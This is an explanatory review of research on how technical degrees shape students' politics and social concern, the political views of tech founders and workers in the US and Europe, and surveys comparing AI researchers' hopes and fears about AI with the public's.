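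"To the right" is relative here, since engineering students also became more liberal during college. The share of engineering and maths students who called themselves liberal or far left rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points among natural scientists. Growing up probably doesn't explain this general move to the left. In a separate national survey, Americans who never went to college kept roughly the same politics between the ages of 18 and 30, and if anything drifted slightly to the right.

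The 0.06 figure covers the broad group of engineering and maths, which includes computer science. The study combines computer science with data degrees and puts computer engineering with electronic engineering. In a finer breakdown, computer science seems to have the smallest rightward effect in the group. Among students who entered from 2010 onwards, the engineering estimate falls to 0.04 and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Many of the younger people now working in AI would have started college in those years.

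The effect on goals is larger than the effect on politics, and it bears more directly on social responsibility. When students rated how important it was to them to help others in difficulty, engineering and maths students finished college 0.14 standard deviations below comparable natural scientists, a wider gap than for business and economics students. Natural scientists' concern for helping others had grown by about 0.11 during college, while the engineers' had stayed roughly the same. Engineering students also finished 0.14 higher on the importance of being well off, although both groups cared less about money at graduation than at entry.

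### How well the large study holds up

Students who give the same answers on a questionnaire can still differ in ways it doesn't cover. For example, a student who switches from physics to engineering may have been drifting rightwards already. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer therefore calculated how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to overturn their results. They assumed a hypothetical trait that predicted students' final politics as well as their politics at entry did, after controlling for everything else. To eliminate the effect, this trait would have to be about 165 times as strongly related to choice of major as entry politics was.

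That is reassuring, but the calculation compared business and economics with the humanities and social sciences, where the estimated effect is 0.22 standard deviations. The engineering effect is only 0.06, so a smaller hidden difference could account for it. The researchers also tested how well their other controls removed differences in students' politics at entry, and gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 remained for the main non-technical subjects. The full analysis also controls for entry politics, which should remove most of this, but an error of that size would matter much more to the engineering estimate than to the business and economics one.

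Another concern is that something in the first year of college changes both a student's politics and their choice of degree. For example, a student might start dating an environmental activist, move to the left and switch to environmental science. To address this, Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer used only the part of students' choices that their plans before college predicted. The estimated effects were similar but somewhat larger.

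They also studied a natural experiment. Some colleges suddenly expanded their business and economics programmes, in a few cases after a large donation, so more students took these subjects for reasons unrelated to their politics. At 104 such colleges, the share of students majoring in business or economics rose by about four percentage points. New students arrived with the same politics as before, but graduates were on average 0.05 standard deviations further to the right.

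This supports the claim that subjects can change people's views, though the size of the implied effect is a little odd. If only the extra four students in every hundred had changed, each would have moved about 1.25 standard deviations to the right, more than five times the main estimate for choosing business over the humanities or social sciences. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer say the two figures aren't directly comparable, since other students may also have taken more business courses. The estimate is also imprecise. If the true average shift was 0.01 standard deviations, near the bottom of the plausible range, each of the extra students would have moved about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is close to the main estimate.

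No such check exists for engineering. The researchers chose business and economics because these programmes had expanded greatly and are the most right-leaning. A bigger engineering school might take its extra students from both left- and right-leaning subjects, which would make any change hard to interpret.

Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer conclude that a degree changes students through teaching. They use "socialization" to mean only the influence of fellow students, though the broader meaning includes teaching. Students whose classmates happened to be more left-wing than those in neighbouring years did not become more left-wing themselves, and expected earnings made no clear difference. In the humanities and social sciences, however, students with more liberal lecturers moved further to the left.

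In engineering and maths, though, lecturers' politics had no measurable effect. The argument that teaching changed the engineers' politics therefore rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. An engineering degree may have little effect on students' politics itself, but leave less room for the courses that move other students to the left.

Their result on classmates is compatible with Schiff and colleagues' finding that students named friends as one of the strongest influences on them, because the two studies measure different things. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer tested whether it matters if this year's classmates are slightly more liberal than last year's. A student can be unaffected by that and still change a great deal after a few arguments with a flatmate.

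### Splitting a gap into what came before and after

In the published tables, the share of engineering and maths students who agreed that, realistically, an individual can do little to change society rose from 26.4 per cent at entry to 30.9 per cent at graduation. Among social science students, it rose from 20.7 to 21.0 per cent. The gap at graduation was 9.9 points, of which 5.7 existed at entry and 4.2 developed during college.

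The split varies a lot from one question to another. This table, based on Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer's figures, gives the percentage of each group who agreed with five statements.

| Statement | Engineering and maths: entry, graduation | Social sciences: entry, graduation | Gap at entry | Gap at graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An individual can do little to change society | 26.4, 30.9 | 20.7, 21.0 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
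| The wealthy should pay a larger share of taxes | 61.2, 58.3 | 61.9, 66.7 | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| The country needs a national health care plan | 62.3, 60.1 | 72.5, 75.0 | 10.2 | 14.9 |
| Racial discrimination is no longer a major problem | 20.7, 18.6 | 14.7, 10.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Climate change should be a federal priority | 64.0, 78.9 | 72.4, 81.7 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

On taxes, the two groups started out almost identical, and nearly the whole gap opened during college. On health care, about two thirds of the gap already existed when they started. On climate change, the engineers and mathematicians nearly caught up, though fewer students answered that question. Technical students don't lose interest in every public issue during their degrees.

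The degree may not have caused the part of each gap that opened during college. Engineering and maths students differ from social science students, and the two groups might have drifted apart even if they had spent those four years doing the same job. The table also classes students by the subject they finished in, so someone who planned to be an engineer, decided that engineering ignored people and switched to sociology counts as a social scientist from the start. The switch widens the gap at entry, even though it happened during college. The gap at entry may also include attitudes that students picked up from engineering before they enrolled.

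On the question about changing society, the raw figure of 4.2 points is close to the better estimate, which uses controls. With the controls in place, engineering and maths raised agreement by 0.04 standard deviations compared with the natural sciences, and the social sciences lowered it by 0.09. The resulting gap of 0.13 is roughly four percentage points if answers follow a bell curve. The raw and controlled figures may not be as close on the other questions.

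More than half of that effect comes from social science students becoming more hopeful than natural scientists, rather than from engineers losing hope. Astin's 1993 work, which Howland and colleagues cite, also found engineering graduates more pessimistic than others about their ability to change society. An engineer who doubts that one person can change anything has less reason to object to a careless AI product launch.

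The same data give a rough answer for politics as a whole, at least for the subjects that differ most. At graduation, business and economics students were about 0.53 standard deviations to the right of humanities and social science students. With the main controls, the gap was 0.24. So a little under half of the original gap looks like the effect of the subject, and the rest comes from differences between the students who chose each subject.

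### Evidence from other countries

European studies also find that much of the difference is already there when students arrive. In Germany, *Support for free-market policies and reforms* (Fischer, Kauder and colleagues, 2017) found that differences in political attitudes between students of different subjects came mostly from selection, except in economics, where studying the subject changed students' views. The Belgian study by Elchardus and Spruyt found both selection and socialisation.

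Economics stands out in both the German and the American research as a subject that changes students' values, while engineering changes them only slightly in the American data. This may be because economics courses spend a lot of time on political subjects such as markets, taxes and incentives, which a course on compilers doesn't cover.

Ma-Kellams and colleagues (2014), in *Not All Education Is Equally Liberal*, concluded that studying science makes people more liberal. That is compatible with the large American study, in which natural science and engineering students both became more liberal during college. Whether a technical degree looks liberalising or conservative depends on the comparison, because technical graduates can be more liberal than they were at 18 and still be less liberal than peers who studied sociology.

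Technical students probably arrive with somewhat different values, and their degrees then add a smaller difference on some questions. The main evidence for self-selection is that gaps already exist among new students. The evidence that training changes values is strongest for engineers' lower interest in helping others and higher interest in money, which Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer studied in a large sample, controlling for what students said at entry. There is little evidence that computing degrees in particular change students. Computing students may lose concern for the public faster than engineers do, but nobody has shown this with a large sample and published figures.

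The American studies also provide little evidence about the many AI researchers who took their first degree in another country. Schiff and colleagues' sample was 96 per cent American.

### Whether ethics teaching moves attitudes

If the degree is partly responsible, changing what it teaches might help, and many universities have added ethics to their technical courses for roughly this reason. The review by Howland and colleagues reports mixed results. Most of the researchers they discuss used the Defining Issues Test, which presents moral dilemmas and measures how people reason about them. In 2005, Drake and colleagues found no significant improvement from either a semester-long ethics course or a short module in an engineering course. In 2006, Loui found modest gains after engineering students worked through a video case about an ethical dilemma.

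Even a single course can produce different results on different tests. In 2019, Hess and colleagues taught graduate engineering students a structured method for thinking through ethical problems. The students' scores rose on a test of reasoning about engineering dilemmas, but not on the Defining Issues Test. They may have learned something useful for engineering that didn't carry over to other parts of life, or they may just have got better at the kind of question they had practised.

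One of the largest studies surveyed 3,914 engineering students at 18 American institutions, 450 of whom answered again two years later. Those 450 were volunteering more and their moral reasoning had improved, but they hadn't learned much more about engineering ethics and had become more likely to cheat.

The main weakness in the evidence for ethics teaching as a remedy is that most of these researchers measured reasoning or knowledge, whereas the worry about technical students is that they feel less responsible for other people. A student who can explain why a facial recognition system is unfair might still be happy to build it. Schiff and colleagues did measure attitudes. They found that students who encountered social responsibility more often in courses for their major finished with a stronger belief that their profession could help solve social problems, but not with greater awareness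 of those problems. Students already interested in social responsibility may have chosen those courses, so even this small gain may not come from the teaching.

Núñez and colleagues want computing departments to teach more ethics and build closer communities among students. Their example is a network of 40 colleges that has used peer tutoring and undergraduate research to help more Hispanic students earn computing degrees. That achievement doesn't show whether the students care more about the public when they graduate.

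Teaching may still make a difference. Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer found that degrees can shift students' political views, and that lecturers matter in subjects where social questions are part of the course. Cech also found her results encouraging in one way, because a programme that can make students less engaged can presumably make them more engaged. But the influence seen in the humanities and social sciences comes from several years of study, far more than a single ethics module provides. Schiff and colleagues suggest relying more on discussion between students, which fits what their interviewees said had changed them, but they haven't tested it as a course.

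All the studies here that follow technical students stop at graduation, before anyone has spent years at a technology company. Be'ery and colleagues (2026) have preregistered a panel study that would follow tech workers in Germany over time.

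## What are the politics of people who work in technology?

Most American technology founders and workers are on the left, although founders share some of libertarians' dislike of regulation. This fits badly with the common picture of the Silicon Valley engineer as a libertarian who wants low taxes, few regulations and a government that leaves people alone. That picture goes back at least to 1996, when Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron described a "Californian Ideology" that mixed free-market individualism with the counterculture and a faith in technology.

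Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, studied the politics of technology founders and chief executives. In the last week of February 2017, they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives listed on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents, most of whom were millionaires. In the same week, they surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

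Three quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent Donald Trump. Ninety-six per cent supported same-sex marriage and 82 per cent favoured gun control. Seventy-six per cent also favoured higher taxes on people earning more than $250,000 a year, and 82 per cent supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes.

Broockman and colleagues also asked whether people would like to live in a society where the government provided only national defence and police protection. Only 23.5 per cent of founders agreed, compared with 44 per cent of Democrats in the general public and 63 per cent of Republicans. This is an extreme version of libertarianism, and a milder libertarian might reject it. The surprisingly high share of Democrats who agreed also suggests that some people said yes without thinking about what they would lose. But very few founders called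 themselves libertarians in pilot surveys, so it's probably true that most of them aren't.

The founders were much closer to Republicans on labour. Eighty-two per cent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers. Seventy-four per cent wanted unions to have less influence, compared with 33 per cent of Democrats in the public and 18 per cent of Democratic donors. When Broockman and colleagues combined all their questions on regulation into one scale, founders scored as more conservative than ordinary Republicans and close to Republican donors.

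They then asked people to choose from four combinations of views on regulating business and taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes. This table gives the percentage of each group that chose each combination.

| View | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, redistribute | 18 | 63 | 3 | 54 | 32 |
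| Don't regulate tightly, redistribute | 60 | 35 | 21 | 36 | 30 |
| Regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Don't regulate tightly, don't redistribute | 19 | 2 | 75 | 4 | 29 |

Of these groups, only founders had a majority that wanted redistribution without tight regulation. The comparison with other rich people is weaker than it looks, because the survey of the public included only about 70 millionaires. Most of the donors were also millionaires, but political donors are presumably more partisan than other wealthy people.

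Wealth, education and gender do not fully explain the founders' views. Founders still differed from the other groups when Broockman and colleagues controlled for education, gender, age and income, and when they compared people living in the same areas.

### Self-interest and principle

Founders have a financial reason to dislike rules that bind their companies. To see whether that was the whole explanation, Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, was fair. They asked the other half about florists who raise their prices on holidays. Ninety-three per cent of founders thought surge pricing was fair, and 96 per cent thought the florists' pricing was fair. Among the public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

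Software founders gain nothing from more expensive roses, so this looks like a real belief about markets. Similar shares of the founders also wanted to reduce the influence of private-sector unions (76 per cent) and public-sector unions (72 per cent), although public-sector unions have little power over technology companies.

Founders' opposition to regulation varies by industry. Broockman and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, their agreement that government regulation does more harm than good, both for business in general and for particular industries. Founders averaged 2.61 for business in general and 2.89 for technology, but only about 2.24 for pharmaceuticals and 2.11 for finance. Ordinary Democrats hardly differed from founders, averaging 2.58 for business in general and 2.77 for technology. Democratic donors thought much better of regulation, averaging 1.67 for business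 in general.

Another question was whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in particular areas, including drones, self-driving cars and internet data. On balance, founders wanted more regulation in these three areas, though they were less enthusiastic than Democrats. On a scale where 0 means increase and 1 means decrease, founders averaged about 0.35 and Democrats about 0.25. The founders' average implies that answers in favour of more regulation outnumbered answers in favour of less by about 30 percentage points.

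Much of their conservatism on regulation therefore seems to be about employment and prices, including how easily companies can fire people, whether they must deal with unions and how much they can charge. Someone can be conservative on these issues and still want the government to check whether self-driving cars are safe.

### Before the money

Founders may have learned to dislike regulation by running companies. To find out whether people hold these views before they start companies, Broockman and colleagues surveyed Stanford students in March 2018. They chose Stanford because it produces more technology founders than any other American university. The sample was small, with 158 computer science majors and 150 biology majors, according to *Tech entrepreneurs don't fit the profile of libertarians* (Dolan, 2018).

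Fifty-seven per cent of the computer science students chose redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 60 per cent of the founders and 39 per cent of the biology students. The student sample was small, so the true gap between computer science and biology students could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 points. The computer science students also resembled founders in thinking it fair for florists and Uber to raise their prices. But their views on unions were similar to those of other Democrats, so founders may have come to dislike unions after they started managing people.

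This is decent evidence that some of the founders' views formed before they succeeded in business. It is weaker evidence that those views formed before they entered the field, because these students had already chosen their subject. Computer science students at Stanford may pick up a high opinion of entrepreneurs from the many people around them who want to start companies. Some may also expect to be rich and hold views that suit the rich, though Broockman and colleagues point out that this wouldn't explain why the students want to tax the wealthy. We also can't assume that students at the other places where AI builders study hold the same views.

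Research on small business owners also suggests that experience affects people's politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Closer Look at Small Business Owners Reveals Their Political Preferences* describes a survey in which business owners with employees were nearly 18 percentage points more likely to vote Republican than people who didn't run a business. Neil Malhotra, who had also worked on the survey of technology founders, found that the owners' views on regulation explained the difference, not personality as he had expected. Dealing with regulation may turn owners against it, though people who already dislike rules may also be more likely to open a business.

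### Tech workers and their employers

Most people who build AI are employees who will never found a company. *Liberal and anti-establishment* (2023), by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, compared American tech workers with employees in other sectors. Selling said in an interview with the Institute for Futures Studies, *Unique values among workers in tech*, that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal and that no other sector was as anti-establishment. He uses "anti-establishment" to mean a distaste for established authority and the ruling class, which includes rejecting the mainstream media and criticising the two-party system.

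The institute's *Why AI is so alert to racism* cites, as part of its evidence on ideology, tech workers' disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who sought the Democratic nomination in 2020. Researchers often infer people's politics from the candidates they support, because Americans who give money to a campaign have to state their occupation and employer. Quartz's *Your job is a good indicator of your politics* explains that the political scientist Adam Bonica scores each donor based on the politics of the candidates they gave to, then compares the scores across industries. For the years 2014 to 2018, Bonica counted only people who had given $200 to at least two candidates, and tech workers were again on the left.

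Donations are less likely than survey answers to be insincere, because people are spending their own money. But most people never donate, and those who do may hold stronger views than their colleagues. A single score based on donations also hides combinations of views, so founders who give to Democrats but want weaker unions would look like ordinary liberals. Support for Sanders is ambiguous too, since one engineer may have liked his healthcare plan while another wanted to protest against the party's leaders.

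Selling and Strimling attribute the pattern to the tech profession rather than to tech firms. If they are right, a programmer at a bank should have much the same politics as a programmer at Google, and programmers bring these views with them when they join AI companies. Selling doesn't claim to know how tech workers come to hold these views, but mentions growing up in an online culture, going to university and high intelligence as possible causes. The first two would be forms of socialisation, and the first would mostly happen before people start work.

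Some evidence suggests that place matters more to people's politics than profession does. *Political contributions by American inventors* (Short, 2024) matched patents with campaign donations to find 30,603 inventors who had donated between 1980 and 2014. Inventors in computing gave heavily to Democrats, while those in fields related to agriculture and resource extraction gave heavily to Republicans. But inventors who gave to Democrats were about as liberal as people of the same gender who worked at the same firm and lived in the same congressional district. As inventors clustered in liberal districts, their donations became more liberal.

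The two findings could both be true. Many of an inventor's colleagues are also engineers, so comparing people within a firm may remove some of the influence of the profession. Short's data also cover every kind of patent, from drugs to trainers, and stop in 2014. Still, they are a reason to doubt that writing code makes people left-wing, since living in San Francisco might have the same effect.

### Founders, managers and staff

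According to Selling, tech leaders are less conservative than leaders in other industries, but their staff are so liberal that the political gap between the two was the fourth largest among 18 sectors. Selling thinks this gap may help explain why tech firms have so many employee protests and whistleblowers.

Managers may also differ politically from chief executives. In ProMarket, Reilly Steel used political donations to estimate the ideology of 97,469 directors and executives at 9,005 American companies. Across all industries, chief executives were the most conservative group and senior managers the most liberal. Corporate leaders moved left by about 0.42 standard deviations between 2001 and 2022, and technology was among the industries that moved considerably. The trend levelled off by 2024 but did not reverse.

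Steel found that most of this shift came from more liberal people replacing conservative ones, and that few individuals changed their minds. The main scores treat each person's ideology as fixed, which would make any shift look like turnover, but Steel reports that the results were much the same with scores that could change over time.

But when Steel weighted donations by size, the average dollar from corporate leaders still went to the right. A few very rich people can therefore make an industry look more conservative than the people in it are, and something like this seems to have happened to technology since 2017.

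Malhotra, who co-wrote the founder survey, guessed in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (2023) that technology elites were moving right on issues such as Covid restrictions, racial equity and free speech, but admitted having no survey evidence. A Washington Post analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans, quoted in FlowingData's *Political contributions from billionaires* (2025), found that many of the technology billionaires among them backed Republicans in 2024. Yet about 80 per cent of donations from the communications and electronics sector in that election cycle went to Democrats, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Democrats Try to Halt Silicon Valley's Swing to the Right* (2025). The share was similar at Google and Microsoft.

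Votes also suggest that most people in the area did not change their political allegiance. Riccardi (2025) reports in *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* that Santa Clara County, which contains most of Silicon Valley, voted 68 to 28 per cent for Kamala Harris. The county had swung 8 points towards Trump, but so had California as a whole. Many people in the county don't work in technology, so this is only indirect evidence about engineers. A former mayor of Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, told Riccardi that the shift was "a handful of people who've gotten the attention."

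Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025) also found a clear lean to the left among 421 software developers surveyed in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. Fifty-two per cent called themselves left-leaning or liberal, 22 per cent centrist and 14 per cent right-leaning or conservative. The rest preferred not to say.

The difference between leaders and staff matters more if leaders decide what gets built. Eighty-one per cent of the developers thought the personal beliefs of their chief executive or founder influenced their products a great deal or a fair amount. Liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to say so.

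### What European developers value

Being a Democrat means little outside the United States, so researchers who compare countries often ask people about their values. The most widely used theory, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, proposes ten basic values that people everywhere recognise but rank differently. These values lie along two axes. One runs from openness to change, which includes independence and novelty, to conservation, which includes security, conformity and tradition. The other runs from self-enhancement, meaning achievement and power, to self-transcendence, meaning concern for others.

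Self-transcendence combines benevolence, which is concern for the people close to you, with universalism, which is concern for all people, including strangers, and for nature. A man who spends every weekend looking after his parents but never thinks about foreign famines is high in benevolence and low in universalism.

Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein applied this scheme to 2012–2020 data from the European Social Survey, which interviews representative samples of people in many countries. The conference version of their work, *The High-Tech Elite?* (2023), compares technology specialists with the general population and with other high-status occupations. It also separates developers, who design and build systems, from the specialists who maintain them. Be'ery and Epstein compared people within the same country and survey round to avoid mistaking national differences for occupational ones.

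Tech workers valued openness to change and self-enhancement more than the public did, and conservation less. They scored higher than the public on universalism (concern for humanity) but lower on benevolence (concern for the people around them). In other high-status occupations, both scores differed from the public's in the same direction. Tech workers' lower benevolence is only relative, since nearly everyone ranks benevolence high.

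Developers were the more extreme group, especially in their rejection of conservation values. *The high-tech elite?* (2025), the journal article that followed, found that people who work in technology but aren't developers had values much like those of managers and professionals. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release about the study, *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025), gives IT support staff and quality testers as examples. A survey that combines both groups as "tech workers" will therefore make developers look less unusual than they are, and the other workers more so.

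When Be'ery and Epstein controlled for age, gender, education and income, the link between working in technology and holding these values weakened, so part of the difference exists because many technology workers are educated young men. Controlling for income may remove too much of the difference, since high pay comes with the job. By contrast, American technology founders' disagreements with Democrats over regulation remained after the same four controls. Some were very large, such as the 41-point gap with ordinary Democrats over the influence of unions. But founders are a small and unusual group, and the controls could easily explain more of the views of an ordinary developer in Leipzig.

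The same researchers then studied political attitudes in *Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025), using the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which asks the same questions in many countries. Tech workers outside the United States tended to share American tech workers' cultural liberalism, but not their economic views or their hostility to the establishment. Developers again held more extreme views than other tech staff or other professionals.

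If programming itself made people distrust authority, it should do so in Poland as well as in California. The American distrust more likely comes from something local, such as the two-party system or the culture of Silicon Valley. Self-selection or the work itself could more plausibly produce cultural liberalism everywhere, although developers in many countries are also similar in age, sex and education, which could also explain it. Be'ery and colleagues' planned German panel study should help separate these explanations.

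An AI laboratory's politics may also depend on where its staff grew up. The many researchers from abroad may be culturally liberal without sharing the American suspicion of institutions, though the European data don't cover developers from India or China.

### From politics to views on AI oversight

None of these studies directly measured how technology workers' political and moral views affect their attitudes toward AI regulation or harm from AI. People who dislike regulation and distrust authority might resist letting a government inspector decide whether a company can release a model, and people who care about everyone's welfare might worry more about a model that harms strangers in distant countries. There are reasons to doubt that these links are simple.

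Founders' views on regulating taxis may not carry over to AI. They were much less hostile to rules for banks and drug companies than to rules for technology, perhaps because they remembered the financial crisis or knew the harm a bad drug can do. Their opinion of an AI safety law may depend on whether they see a powerful model as more like a taxi app or a new drug. In 2017, they leaned towards more regulation of self-driving cars, drones and internet data, but few people then were proposing that governments be able to stop a company from releasing a chatbot.

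Distrust of authority could lead people to oppose or support outside oversight of AI. An engineer who distrusts the government may not want officials to control AI, while one who distrusts powerful people in general may be just as suspicious of the chief executive and want someone outside the company to have access to its test results. The second engineer might prefer independent auditors or a free press to a new federal agency. The protests and whistleblowing that Selling describes come from this broader distrust.

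Universalism can also lead to opposite views on AI. Concern for all of humanity can make someone cautious about a technology that might kill people, or impatient for it if they think it will cure diseases and more people will die with every year of delay. Two developers with identical values might still disagree about AI because they differ on how likely each outcome is.

The closest evidence is Miklian and Hoelscher's survey, which asked developers about harm to democracy. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that technology companies can unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties and fair elections, and 12 per cent disagreed. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to emphasise such harms, but the two groups agreed on many questions. Centrists stood out more, with over half choosing "neutral" or "not sure" when asked whether technology influences democracy. If this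 also holds for AI, being a centrist may predict indifference to its risks better than being a conservative does.

Miklian and Hoelscher's respondents answered on their phones, and the results don't control for age or employer, so small differences between the groups don't mean much. People who agree that technology can do harm may not want someone else to have the power to stop it. A developer might think that social media damages elections and still believe that the engineers who built it are the best people to fix it.

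## How do AI researchers' judgements about AI differ from the public's?

AI researchers expect far more good from AI than the public does, but they worry about many of the same harms. The largest comparison is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team, at University College London, surveyed people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 replies from 92 countries. They compared the answers with 2023 surveys of the British public.

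Eighty-seven per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the public. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 54 per cent of researchers saw more benefits than risks and 33 per cent saw a rough balance.

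Part of the gap is a difference in certainty. About 15 per cent of the public took no position, compared with about 4 per cent of researchers. Among those who took one, 91 per cent of researchers and 67 per cent of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 24.

### Benefits

Researchers and the public differ most when asked only about benefits. Thirty-six per cent of the British public said they didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of the researchers.

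In the United States, too, AI experts are more optimistic about AI than the public. For the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) compared 1,013 AI experts living in the country with a national sample of adults. Seventy-six per cent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally and 15 per cent expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24 per cent expected benefit, 43 per cent expected harm, and the rest weren't sure. Seventy-three per cent of the experts, but only 23 per cent of the public, thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

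*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) suggests that the disagreement between AI researchers and the public is almost entirely about benefits. Bao asked 2,352 US-based researchers who had published AI papers how likely AI was to have ten effects, on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain). A sample of 2,700 American adults had answered the same questions two years earlier.

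| How likely is AI to... | AI scientists, 2022 | US public, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| help fight terrorism | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| reduce bias in human decisions | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| displace workers | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
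| worsen inequality | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |

The scientists rated every benefit as more likely than the public did, by as much as 1.5 points. On the five harms, the two groups' ratings differed by at most 0.3 points.

Averages like these can hide large differences between people. A scientist who gives every item a 4 and one who gives every item a 7 would both seem to think the good and the bad balance out, but the first has no strong opinion and the second expects AI to transform society for better and worse. To separate such people, Bao grouped respondents by their whole set of answers. In this method, a program identifies a few typical answer patterns and estimates which one each person fits best, and the researcher then names the patterns.

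Bao, Calice and Brossard published a version of this analysis in 2025. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, it classed 40.9 per cent of the scientists as "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Another 20.6 per cent of the scientists were positive, seeing high benefits and low risks, compared with 4.4 per cent of the public. Sceptics, who saw high risks and low benefits, made up 9.5 per cent of the scientists and 25.3 per cent of the public. Most of the others gave middling answers.

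The sizes of these groups depend on the details of the method. In the 2022 dissertation, which used the same survey of scientists, Bao sorted scientists and the public separately and found that 21 per cent of scientists were sceptics, more than twice the later figure. The share of ambivalent scientists was 41 per cent both times. It's therefore fairly safe to say that ambivalence is the most common attitude among AI scientists, but the share of outright sceptics is less certain.

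Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public in 2025, and found much gloomier views. Forty-six per cent of the practitioners thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 83 per cent of the public. Over the next ten years, 51 per cent of the practitioners and 77 per cent of the public expected a negative effect. Loakman and Lin suggest that some of these practitioners stay in the field because they hope to steer it in a better direction.

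The gap between the groups is familiar, but 46 per cent is hard to reconcile with the 9 per cent of researchers in the London survey who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The surveys were a year apart and asked different questions, and someone can dislike what AI has done so far and still think it worth developing. Loakman and Lin also recruited informally, using university email lists, social media and industry contacts, and finding members of the public on Reddit and on SurveySwap, a site for finding survey respondents. Their results are a useful check on the direction of the gap, but they can't show how pessimistic AI practitioners are in general.

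### Harms

O'Donovan and colleagues showed researchers a list of possible harms that the British public had also seen. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was reduced social interaction.

The team also asked researchers to describe in their own words the one thing that worried them most about AI, and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common (10.6 per cent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk was the main worry of 3.4 per cent. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, for example the danger of trusting AI with important decisions without knowing that it shares our interests.

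O'Donovan and colleagues treat the low figure for existential risk as a corrective to the subject's prominence in the media and in policy. The figure shows that most AI researchers don't name extinction as their biggest worry, but it doesn't measure how many worry about it less than about something else. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of human extinction might still write "misinformation" because she sees it every day. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* collects such forecasts directly.

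How the team sorted the answers also matters. It had separate categories for existential risk, alignment, "disempowerment" (1 per cent), advanced AI (2 per cent) and unspecified safety fears (1.6 per cent), so a worry about powerful AI could fall into any of the five. Together the five come to 12 per cent, although some answers fall into more than one category and some people in the "advanced AI" group were more interested than afraid. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement.

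Fear of losing control of AI may be more common among the public than among AI researchers. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared 330 American adults with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential people in AI. The public feared AI getting out of control, whereas the *Time* group talked more about regulation and saw many more benefits. But that group included artists and politicians as well as researchers, and their views came from magazine interviews, where people tend to say what suits their public role. The paper's suggestion that they talk about regulation to distract from making money is speculation. It would be odd if ordinary people worried more about losing control of AI than the people who build it, and nobody has yet asked both groups the same open question.

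### Differences among researchers

Women in AI are more worried about some harms than men are. In the London survey, 8 per cent of women named bias as their biggest worry, compared with 4 per cent of men. Almost all the researchers agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups, but women agreed more strongly.

In Bao's survey, men and women saw similar levels of risk, but men rated the benefits 0.2 points higher on the 7-point scale after controlling for age, politics, field and other characteristics. McClain and colleagues found that the gap between men and women was wider among experts than among the public. This suggests that working in AI doesn't give men and women the same outlook.

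Whether researchers worked in firms or universities made less difference than one might expect. Those in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and to name hype (7 per cent against 4) or jobs (9 against 7) as their main worry. Almost none of them named the environment, compared with 2 per cent of university researchers. But the two groups gave similar answers on whether AI companies should need permission to use people's work, and about 3 per cent of each named existential risk, according to Karanam.

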